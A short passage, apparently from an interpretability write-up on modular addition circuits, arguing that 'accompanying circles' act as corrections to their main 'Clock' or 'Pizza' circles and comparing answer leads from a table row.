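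Accompanying circles are not copies in this sense, since they use a different formula and push against the right answer on many pairs. It makes more sense to treat each one as a correction to its main circle and count the pair as one unit. A hybrid would also need more than one formula, so calling it a single algorithm with a voting step would hide a difference that affects its errors. In the table's third row, a Clock circle at frequency 17 gives 4 + 30 a much larger lead than it has with three Pizza circles, though the lead for 17 + 17 is the same in both.
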